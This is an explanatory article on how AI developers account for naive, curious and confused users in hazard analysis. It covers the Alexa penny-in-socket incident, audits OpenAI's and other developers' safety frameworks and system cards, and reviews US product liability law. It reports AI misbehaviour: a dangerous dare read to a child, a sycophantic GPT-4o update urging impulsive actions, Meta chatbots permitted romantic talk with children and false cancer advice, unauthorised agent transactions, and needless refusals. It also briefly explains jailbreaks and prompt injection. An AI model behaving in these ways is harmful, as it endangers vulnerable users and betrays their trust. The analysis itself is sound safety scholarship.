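# How AI developers account for naive, curious and confused users in hazard analysis

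## What a hazard analysis is and which users it may miss

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for ways a product could hurt people, including by accident. Manufacturers of medical devices, machines and household goods do it before selling a product. The method applies equally to chatbots and voice assistants, which ordinary people use at home unsupervised. Some of those people are children, some are in a crisis, and some misunderstand what a chatbot is. They may use the system in ways its developer didn't plan, without intending to attack it. Critics hold that AI developers' safety work tends to overlook these users.

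An incident from December 2021 illustrates the basic terms. A ten-year-old girl had been doing physical challenges from a teacher's YouTube videos, such as rolling over with a shoe held on one foot. She then asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for another. According to a tweet preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Alexa Recommended Dangerous TikTok Challenge to Ten-Year-Old Girl* (2021), she said, "Tell me a challenge to do". Alexa replied with a passage from a community website that described pushing a phone charger halfway into a wall socket, then touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* quotes more of the original article, including the line "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!", which Alexa left out.

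Nobody was harmed, and the girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, wrote that her daughter was too smart to try the challenge. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021) reports that Livdahl tweeted about Alexa's answer on a Sunday and said by late Monday that Amazon seemed to have fixed it. Amazon called the answer an error and said it had acted as soon as it learned of it.

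Safety engineers have a settled vocabulary for such events. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For the maker of a voice assistant, the useful choice of hazard here is the assistant reading out a dangerous dare, because the maker can change that, though an electrician would name the live prongs. A hazardous situation arises when someone is exposed to the hazard. Here, the girl has heard the answer and has a charger, a socket and a coin within reach. The coin touching the prongs would be a hazardous event, and a resulting shock, burn or house fire would be the harm.

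Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The severity here was high, as Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* cites reports of violent shocks, fires and people losing fingers and hands. In ISO/IEC's scheme, probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the person's chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the simplest version, an analyst multiplies three numbers: the chance that a user hears the dare, the chance that a user who hears it tries it, and the chance that a user who tries it fails to avoid the harm. The girl's good sense made the second number small for her but not for other children who might hear the dare, so her lucky outcome is weak evidence of the risk across all of Alexa's users.

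### The steps in order

ISO/IEC sets out a procedure that begins with people and ends with a tolerable level of risk. The medical device standard from ISO (2019) is similar but adds monitoring. Together they give six steps, illustrated here with a home voice assistant.

1. Define the use and the users. The maker writes down what the product is for, who is likely to use it (vulnerable users included), who else it may affect, and how people may foreseeably misuse it. A speaker in a family kitchen has children on this list from the start.
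2. Find the hazards. For each kind of use, the maker asks what could hurt someone. A child asks for something to do, the assistant searches the web, and the web is full of dares.
3. Estimate the risk, separately for each group of users where the groups differ. An adult will mostly laugh at the coin dare. Some children will try it.
4. Add safeguards. The assistant could answer requests for challenges from a list that staff have checked, and never from a web search.
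5. Judge the residual risk, meaning what remains after the safeguards. If it is still above the tolerable level, the maker goes back to the fourth step.
6. Monitor the product in use, to learn whether the safeguards work and what the analysis missed.

Amazon's fix belongs to the sixth step, but the first step is meant to identify cases like a bored child's request. The order matters because if the maker leaves a group of users off the list at the start, nobody looks for the hazards those users face, estimates their risk or designs safeguards with them in mind. Only monitoring can then correct the omission, and by then someone may have been hurt.

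The fifth step depends on what "safe" means. In its guide, ISO/IEC observes that the public often takes the word to mean protection from all hazards, whereas engineers use it to mean freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on "the current values of society". ISO/IEC also warns that a maker can control risk better in a workplace, where there is training and protective equipment, than in a home. A consumer chatbot comes without such training or equipment.

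For the second step, a developer can work from past incidents. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, for incidents involving chatbots and large language models. Of the 135 they found, they kept the 52 in which a system's output led, or could have led, to a bad outcome. They sorted the underlying problems into ten categories, including false information, bad advice, leaked data, toxic content and emotional bonds with the user. Only one category name, "information enabling malicious actions", refers to ill intent, though an ill-meaning user can exploit several of the others. A list like this is limited to hazards that have already made the news.

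A modern chatbot can fail in the same way as Alexa did in 2021, even though Alexa was fetching a passage from the web and a chatbot composes its own text. Many chatbots first search a set of documents and then write a reply from what they find. The model may misstate its sources, as Stanley and Lettie explain, and leaving out a warning is one way to misstate them.

### Threat models start from an opponent

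A threat model starts instead with the people who might deliberately abuse a system. Analysts describe their aims and skills, then look for ways they could succeed. SiliconANGLE recalled that the security firm Check Point had found a problem of this kind in Alexa, a bug that could have let hackers install malicious apps on a device without the owner's knowledge. The coin answer involved no intruder, so there was no hostile aim or route of attack to analyse. The girl wanted a game and the website's article warned against the stunt, but Alexa still gave a dangerous instruction.

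Writers on AI risk make the same distinction. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats accidental and unintended behaviour as a safety problem and malicious action as a security problem. Its example of a safety problem is a user who relies on a model's incorrect medical advice. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, puts attacks and unintentional failures in separate categories because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

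Attackers and naive users call for different defences. An attacker who meets a refusal rewords the request and tries again, so the defender tests how much rewording a filter can withstand. A child's request for a challenge contains no suspicious words, so a filter that looks for hostile requests would let it through even if the answer were dangerous.

The word "misuse" causes trouble here, because the two disciplines use it differently. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) lists under misuse such things as deepfakes, disinformation operations and jailbreaking, which means wording a prompt so as to get round a model's refusals. Product safety engineers have something milder in mind. For ISO/IEC, reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", and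 a note extends this to all types of users, with the elderly, children and people with disabilities as examples. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, comes close to this sense when it counts among unintentional harms those in which "users unknowingly misuse the system". So a developer who reports having studied misuse may have studied criminals only. (How much of this behaviour the law expects a developer to foresee is a separate matter.)

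### Five people, one answer

A threat model covers the adversary, and a product is designed for the intended user, who understands it well enough and uses it as the developer planned. Three other kinds of people may also use it: naive users, who do not know the danger; curious users, who explore or play, sometimes because of the danger; and confused users, who misunderstand the system or the situation. Suppose each of these five people hears Alexa's coin answer.

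| Who hears it | What this person knows and wants | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | An adult after a rainy-day game, who knows that the prongs are live | Asks for a different challenge and trusts Alexa a little less |
| Adversary | Someone who wants to get a schoolmate hurt | Gains almost nothing, since the dare had already gone round TikTok |
| Naive user | A child who has never learned that half-inserted prongs carry current | May follow the instruction to the letter and get a shock |
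| Curious user | A teenager who has heard about the sparks and wants to see them | May try it, carefully, and misjudge how bad it can get |
| Confused user | Someone who believes that Amazon checks every challenge beforehand | May set aside their own doubts because the device suggested it |

The words, the current and the worst possible outcome are the same in every row, but the probability that the person acts differs. This answer helps the adversary least. If the request were for help making a toxin, the order would be reversed, and developers have good reason to study adversaries for such cases.

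These labels describe a person at a given moment. An electrician who sees the danger in the coin dare may know nothing about the safe dose of a painkiller. The girl in the story was playing, as a curious user does, but she knew not to do what Alexa suggested. Users with any of these labels may also be vulnerable, which ISO/IEC defines as being at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or inability to access safety information. A vulnerable person can also be the intended user, as with a chatbot for people with eating disorders.

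Confusion deserves particular attention because chatbots talk like people. Stanley and Lettie treat this as one of two main factors behind the incidents they studied. In one, Meta's chatbot told members of a parents' support group about its own, invented child. Children are more likely than adults to make this sort of mistake. Nomisha Kurian, whose 2024 study of children and chatbots is described in the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*, argues that a friendly, lifelike design encourages a child to trust a system that may not understand what the child feels or needs. Human-factors engineers classify the resulting errors by whether the person's perception, understanding or action went wrong.

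### What a chatbot can know about its user

A shop assistant can see that a customer is ten years old, but a chatbot can draw on at most the text of the conversation, account data, stored memory of earlier conversations, and an estimate of the user's age.

A message sometimes indicates something about the user, for example by mentioning homework or a prescription, but often it could come from anyone, as with "Tell me a challenge to do". Children's messages are also hard to interpret because they often contain unusual speech patterns and ambiguous phrases, according to the University of Cambridge's account of Kurian's work. Account data may include a date of birth, but the user may have made it up. Stored memory consists of notes from past conversations that the software passes to the model with the new message. If a user mentions an eating disorder in March and asks about fasting in a new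 conversation in June, the model can receive the earlier remark only through stored memory.

OpenAI estimates the age of ChatGPT users from several signals. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the owner's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, adds the general topics of conversation. The estimate can overrule the date of birth that the user gave. If it points to someone under 18, the account moves into ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version goes to every under-18 the company can detect. OpenAI says that the version may reduce content such as viral challenges that could push risky or harmful behaviour, which would include the coin dare.

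OpenAI concedes that its age prediction "is not perfect". An adult mistaken for a teenager gets an email and can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. There is no such remedy when a fifteen-year-old is mistaken for an adult, because the teenager has little reason to complain. OpenAI also stops predicting an account's age once someone has verified it as an adult's, so a child who borrows a parent's verified account counts as an adult. According to Koh (2026), in *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors*, the automatic sorting applies to registered users. Age is also only one of the grounds of vulnerability that ISO/IEC lists. An age estimate doesn't show whether a forty-year-old reads poorly, is in the middle of a psychotic episode, or believes that a doctor is typing the replies.

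A developer still has to do the first step of a hazard analysis. It knows that many of its users are children and can plan for them as a group, even though the chatbot may be unable to tell whether a particular user is a child.

### The claim about neglected users

Several recent works suggest that developers and researchers plan mainly for people other than naive, curious and confused users. This claim can be tested by checking whether safety assessments of AI systems concentrate on adversaries and intended users and give the other three groups much less attention.

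*Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most evaluations leave out the user. Capability tests use jailbreak prompts and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to find out whether a model will help with a cyber intrusion or a biological weapon. Propensity tests look for tendencies such as deception, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Both mostly examine single prompts and replies, without accounting for who is asking or why. However, sycophancy matters to confused users, so even on this description the tests don't leave out ordinary people entirely.

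Two years before ChatGPT for Teens, Kurian called children "probably AI's most overlooked stakeholders" and wanted companies to build child safety into the whole design process instead of correcting themselves after an incident, as they were doing. According to the University of Cambridge, Kurian also found the oversight understandable because large numbers of people had only recently begun to use the technology.

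Incident counts give the claim mixed support. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* classifies 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and finds that unreliable outputs and biases are the most common failures, while academic literature "often over-focuses on adversarial attacks". But it also calls misuse, which it treats as largely deliberate, the most prevalent threat for generative AI.

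Developers also differ in how safely their chatbots respond to users in crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared how companion apps and general-purpose chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per trial and the general models 5.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 formed a clearly safer tier, while Grok 4.3 fell into the most harmful tier along with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. This wide spread suggests that developers don't all neglect people in crisis to the same degree, but it doesn't show which of them considered such users before release. The most direct public evidence of that is what developers have written about their users.

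## Checking whom developers' published risk assessments describe

Large AI developers publish two kinds of document about their models' risks. A frontier safety framework is a standing policy on catastrophic risks from the strongest models, and a system card is the safety report that accompanies a particular model. Nearly every risk that developers name in these documents involves a person doing something, such as following an answer or planning an attack. A reader can record who that person is for each risk.

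### How to run the audit

1. Give every risk or test its own row. "Biological weapons" is one row and "eating disorders, users under 18" is another. A heading as broad as "misuse" needs splitting first.
2. Record who acts. This may be a user, an outsider (someone who plants instructions on a web page, for example) or the model itself.
3. Record what the actor wants and what the actor knows, as separate entries. An unskilled terrorist and a curious teenager may know equally little chemistry.
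4. Record who suffers the harm. In a weapons attack it is mostly strangers, and in a mental health crisis it is mostly the user.
5. Record what a bad result does to the release. A rule that a model must have safeguards before release binds the developer. A promise to keep monitoring doesn't.

If the developer leaves something out, the entry is "not stated", even if the answer seems obvious. The relevant rows are those in which the user suffers the harm and had no hostile aim. If a developer has such rows and some describe risks that can delay a release, the charge of neglect is weak. If none of the risks can delay a release, the developer has considered these users but hasn't committed to acting on their behalf. The audit covers only what developers publish, and their internal assessments may differ.

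### OpenAI's criteria for catastrophic risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, deals with capabilities that could lead to severe harm. By severe harm OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
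- Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in harm on the scale just given.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that threat actor using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

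Three areas pass: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up AI research). In each area, a model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold when it creates an unprecedented one.

OpenAI plans its safeguards around a malicious user and a misaligned model, meaning one that causes the harm on its own. It calls these "two of the main ways" in which risks come about, so the list isn't meant to be complete, but it leaves out well-meaning users who get hurt. The tests also try to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract.

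The thresholds do affect release, because a model that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. In practice, the thresholds lead to added safeguards more than they prevent launches. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it broadly after its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

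Before April 2025 the framework also covered persuasion. OpenAI removed it because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns them instead to the company's Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Most of these measures concern political actors, but OpenAI also said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded".

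Ordinary users may have lost little from the change if OpenAI was mainly thinking of election interference. Still, persuasion was the category where harm from a conversation with a model could most naturally have reached a threshold.

### Whether harm spread over many conversations can count

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and over a year its bad medical answers or harmful encouragement in a crisis lead to death or grave injury for one in 100,000 of them. At that hypothetical rate, 5,000 people would be harmed. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets no time limit and doesn't require the harm to come from a single event, so 5,000 separate cases would seem to meet the definition.

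The other criteria are harder to meet, though the causal path is plausible and OpenAI already measures replies to users in distress. "Net new" is arguable, because people found bad advice online in 2021 too, but not from a patient conversational partner available at all hours at little cost. Scattered harm is most likely to fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. Each death is irreversible, but the total builds up slowly, and a developer who notices can change the model to prevent more. The framework therefore excludes slow harm because the developer can correct it, which is reasonable only if the developer notices, and a user who takes the wrong dose may never report it.

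OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, which sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework has a lower threshold. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident".

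Fifty deaths is far fewer than thousands, but sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations look like sixty incidents, not one. OpenAI leaves "single incident" undefined, and the figure follows the word "including", so it is an example, not a limit. One could also argue that a faulty update is itself one incident, however many conversations it affects. There is a precedent for such an update, though not for the death toll. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April that year, that had the model "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. It is unclear whether the company or a regulator would treat something like that as a single incident.

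The four risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also leave little room for naive, curious or confused users. OpenAI explains harmful manipulation through influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It also gives manipulation no risk tiers, calls its approach "exploratory", and thinks monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand. So even if a harm to scattered users did qualify as manipulation, no published tier would trigger a delay. Such users do come into the monitoring step of a hazard analysis, because OpenAI's incident response plans include user feedback and press reports among the ways the company may learn of a problem.

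### Other developers and the EU code

The frameworks of the other large developers describe much the same actors. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI acknowledges it as a partial source for its own five criteria. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version of May 2025, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that can do AI research. Both companies described attackers, or a model advancing beyond its developers' control. Neither set a threshold for users getting hurt through misunderstanding.

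Google DeepMind came closer in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. Besides thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, it included one for harmful manipulation, which concerns models able to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with the model. This covers harm through conversation and doesn't seem to require a single incident. But the harm must still reach a severe scale, and the definition depends on the model's ability to manipulate, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives a child a bad answer by mistake.

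OpenAI's governance framework lists the same four risks that the EU code of practice, published in July 2025, singles out, because OpenAI wrote the framework partly to comply with the code. The underlying law, the EU's AI Act, is broader. Its definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health that can spread at scale, and the code asks developers to look for risks beyond the four. A developer could therefore add dangerous health advice or emotional dependence to its list, but OpenAI's published summary includes only the four.

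### The novice in a weapons test

One figure in these documents, OpenAI's "novice", sounds like a naive user but is a potential threat actor. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk covers models that give meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating a known threat, and it defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The Astra card describes the same level as a "novice pursuing a known pathogen" and considers threat actors from lone wolves to state programmes.

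In the audit, this novice's knowledge is "little skill" and their intent is "to kill people", so the novice is an unskilled adversary. A confused user may have just as little skill but doesn't want the dangerous outcome. A model that gives muddled chemistry could therefore look safe when tested with the novice and still be dangerous to the confused user. If a would-be poisoner misreads the model's instructions and fails, the result counts in favour of safety, but someone cleaning a bathroom who misreads an answer about bleach can end up breathing chlorine.

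(OpenAI's governance framework does speak of chemical and biological "attacks or accidents". The examples it gives of how a model would contribute are lower barriers for malicious actors and a greater impact from weapons and materials.)

Experiments with novices have the same limit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about weapons, at least for those models, which are now well behind the best. It has little bearing on naive users, because the trial measured success at tasks the researchers had set. A trial about confusion would need to measure something else, such as whether people misread an answer and then did something dangerous.

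### Where ordinary users do appear

OpenAI deals with most harms to its own users outside its catastrophic-risk policies, through tests reported in other parts of its system cards. This testing has grown quickly.

In October 2025 OpenAI created new tests for mental health and for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT). The scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* show why they were needed. The default ChatGPT model of 15 August 2025 scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, where 1 means that no reply broke OpenAI's rules. The version of 3 October scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average use. Even so, people were already using the low-scoring August model when OpenAI introduced the tests with its replacement.

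OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) followed in August 2026 with dedicated tests for users under 18. They cover six areas: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, self-harm and gore. Alexa's coin dare would belong in the first area, where the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.865 and the model it replaced scored 0.725. On eating disorders, the new model scored 0.808 and the old one 0.635. OpenAI calls the result for dangerous challenges a gain but also says it observed no statistically significant differences, so it is unclear how much the gain means.

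The tests have since become routine. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 areas and on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, has sections on users under 18 and on another test, MentalHealthBench.

Naive adults also appear, though less visibly. OpenAI counts factual errors in answers to difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where a person who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to spot the mistake. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer such errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The Astra card partly addresses careless instructions, with tests of models on computer tasks that involved ambiguous requests and confusingly similar files. Without a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant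 tests and Astra in 6.8%. With the policy, which users get by default, the figures were 7.4% and 4.3%.

So the simple complaint that developers test only against attackers is false for OpenAI, but its coverage is uneven. It has separate tests for users in crisis and for teenagers, and none for someone who thinks that a doctor is typing the replies, unless that belief shows up as emotional reliance or a mental health problem. OpenAI also uses the language of attacker testing to describe its tests of other users. It calls its mental health conversations "adversarial user simulations", and it says its hardest tests on self-harm and violence check whether the model recognises "implicit signs of harmful intent", which a child who wants a game would not give.

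| Risk or test at OpenAI | Who acts | What the actor wants and knows | Who suffers the harm | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Novice or expert attacker | To cause mass harm; skill varies | Mostly strangers | Safeguards required before release |
| Cyberattacks | Attacker, or a model exceeding its authority | Attacker wants access, money or disruption | People who depend on the systems | Safeguards required before release |
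| AI self-improvement | Model and its developer | No hostile aim needed | Potentially everyone | Security controls at High; halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Harmful manipulation | Organiser of an influence campaign | To sway public opinion | The public | No risk tiers yet |
| Mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm | User in distress | Often ambiguous | The user | No published pass mark |
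| Under-18 tests | Teenager | Varies; some cases are adversarial | The teenager | No published pass mark |
| Errors on medical, legal and financial questions | Person with a question | Wants an answer; may not spot an error | The user | No published pass mark |
| Computer tasks with ambiguous requests | Model acting for a user | User wants an ordinary job done | User or employer | No published pass mark |

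### Thresholds, disclosure and the power to stop a release

For catastrophic risks, OpenAI defines in advance what would count as dangerous, then rates its models against those definitions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and Astra alone High in self-improvement. Readers can look up what each rating requires OpenAI to do.

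OpenAI publishes scores for harms to users and compares them with earlier models' scores. It tests the bare model "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar", but it doesn't say what score meets that bar. Comparison with the last model is a poor substitute, since a new model can seem acceptable by matching a bad predecessor. The GPT-5 model of August 2025, for example, would have set a very low standard for mental health.

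Disclosure is the only respect in which the user-harm track is as good or better. OpenAI publishes figures for each kind of harm, but it keeps the full report on Astra's safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks internal because parts of it could help attackers. OpenAI notes that the tests use deliberately hard cases, so the figures don't show how often things go wrong, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

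They also cover only the model's replies, not the whole product. In October 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, rated the teenagers' version of ChatGPT an unacceptable risk. Testers had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the version's launch. It kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no alert reached the parent. A model can still score high for its replies about self-harm despite that failure, because the test of those replies doesn't include the alert.

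Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that, after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with model behaviour as launch-blocking, like other safety risks. But the company has published no rule setting a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell when the promise applies. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a statistically significant drop on its self-harm test, citing live experiments that had shown no increase in bad replies. That may have been the right decision, but for a weapons threshold, OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards were sufficient under a rule it had already published.

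### Meta's rules for chats with children

An audit of published documents can miss a company's internal rules, as Meta's case shows. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

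Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to hold romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them.

Meta's rules named children and distinguished them by age, but drew the line in the wrong place. This is arguably a worse failure than leaving a group out, because the usual remedy, considering more kinds of user, would not have fixed it. An outsider who read only Meta's public framework, which covers cyberattacks and weapons, would not have learned about the problem.

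### Whether withstanding experts protects everyone else

A developer might answer much of this by pointing to its adversarial testing and arguing that if skilled people spend weeks trying to get something dangerous out of a model and fail, a ten-year-old won't do it by accident.

The reasoning is sound for content that the developer forbids to everyone. If a skilled adversary can obtain every output that an ordinary user happens upon, but can't obtain any forbidden output, then the ordinary user won't happen upon a forbidden output either. For example, if no expert can persuade a model to explain nerve agents, the model won't explain them to a child.

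Defenses against prompt injection benefit ordinary users even more directly. In these attacks, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email for the user's AI agent to follow. The attacker is after the user's data or money, and the user may be entirely naive. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks in its internal tests rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra.

The argument fails for content outside F. Most of what hurts naive and confused users is permitted, because it is harmless to most people or because nobody thought to forbid it. In an extreme example reported by Reuters, Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to claim that late-stage colon cancer is typically treated by poking the stomach with healing quartz crystals, since no policy required its information to be accurate. A frightened patient might act on that claim, but an expert attacker would have no reason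 to try to extract it, and a test of resistance to attack wouldn't count it as a failure.

The assumption that adversarial testing covers every failure naive users might encounter is also weaker than it seems. Testers try the attacks they can think of, and a lonely person's conversation over several weeks may lead to a failure that none of those attacks would reveal.

OpenAI's results fit this. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors but did significantly worse on self-harm. The GPT-5 model that scored 0.273 on mental health scored 0.933 on extremism. The mental health and extremism tests differ in difficulty, so their scores are only loosely comparable, but resistance to one kind of danger didn't guarantee resistance to the other.

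Stronger defences can also lead a model to refuse more harmless requests from ordinary users. On requests about biology, Astra's score for safe handling of the most severe cases rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. That seems a good trade-off for bioweapons, but it would be a worse one for questions about medicines, where someone who is refused may guess the dose.

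### Why developers put catastrophes first

Developers have a serious case for putting severe harms first. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many harms below the bar. The size of a harm isn't enough to justify this priority, since a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as 100 certain deaths. A better argument is that developers can correct some failures after they occur. A company can learn from complaints, logs and news reports that its chatbot handles eating disorders badly, and then retrain it, but it can't rely on that process for an engineered pandemic. OpenAI makes a version of this point when it writes that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

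Strict thresholds are also easier to write for weapons, because experts can list the stages of making a pathogen and test a model on each. It is much harder to say how many clumsy replies to grieving people are too many, particularly since refusing to discuss grief would also hurt people. California's act and the EU code also encourage developers to focus on severe threats such as weapons, since both require them to publish how they manage catastrophic or systemic risks.

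These are good reasons for having separate rules for catastrophes, but weaker reasons for leaving the user-harm track without a pass mark. OpenAI already runs the tests, reports the results to three decimal places and can tell when a drop in score is statistically significant. It could name the score below which it would delay a release, and explain any exceptions. The argument about learning from harm also depends on the developer hearing about it, and a user who has misunderstood an answer often doesn't know there is anything to report.

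## Which misuse the law expects a developer to foresee

Courts and legislators decide which injuries a developer may have to pay for, so product law sets a minimum scope for its hazard analysis, regardless of which risks to users the developer includes in its published policies. In both the United States and the European Union, that minimum includes much of what children, careless people and people who misunderstand a product predictably do with it. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot counts as a product and how much a developer owes to users who break its rules.

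### The American tests for a defective product

No general federal statute requires chatbot developers to carry out a hazard analysis. The pressure to do one comes from lawsuits after an injury, mostly under state law. Many state courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. The Restatement has legal force only where a state's courts or legislature adopt it.

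Section 2 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked wheel. A design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The same test applies to warnings, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

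Suppose a ten-year-old tries the coin dare that Alexa read out in 2021 and gets a shock. Her lawyers would argue that the maker could have foreseen that a child would ask for a challenge and try it. They would propose another design, such as a list of challenges checked by staff, and argue that it would have prevented the shock at a reasonable cost. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that they would not need a prototype, or proof that anyone had sold such a design, if an expert testified that the maker could reasonably have adopted it. But the court would consider the design's overall safety, not only its effect on this accident. A chatbot that refused every question about medicines, for example, might not be judged safer overall, because refusals carry risks too.

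Lawyers call this weighing of risks, costs and benefits the risk-utility test. Courts often call the resulting liability strict, meaning that the plaintiff need not prove carelessness, but in design and warning cases applying the test is close to judging whether the maker acted reasonably. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law* concludes that negligence principles now indisputably control such cases.

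Under the older consumer-expectations test, from the second Restatement of 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. About half the states have abandoned or restricted the test in favour of risk-utility, according to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024). Critics call it vague and easy for juries to misuse, while supporters think it best reflects the plaintiff-friendly aims of product liability. Much of the chatbot litigation is in Florida and California. Florida's Supreme Court kept the test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), and California allows either test in suitable cases.

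The choice of test matters for confused users. Under the consumer-expectations test, if a chatbot's confident manner and its developer's advertising lead ordinary people to trust its medical answers, a dangerous answer falls short of what they expect. This protection weakens as the public learns to expect mistakes from chatbots. Under the risk-utility test, the error still counts against the developer, whatever people expect, if the developer could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.

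### Misuse, obvious dangers and children

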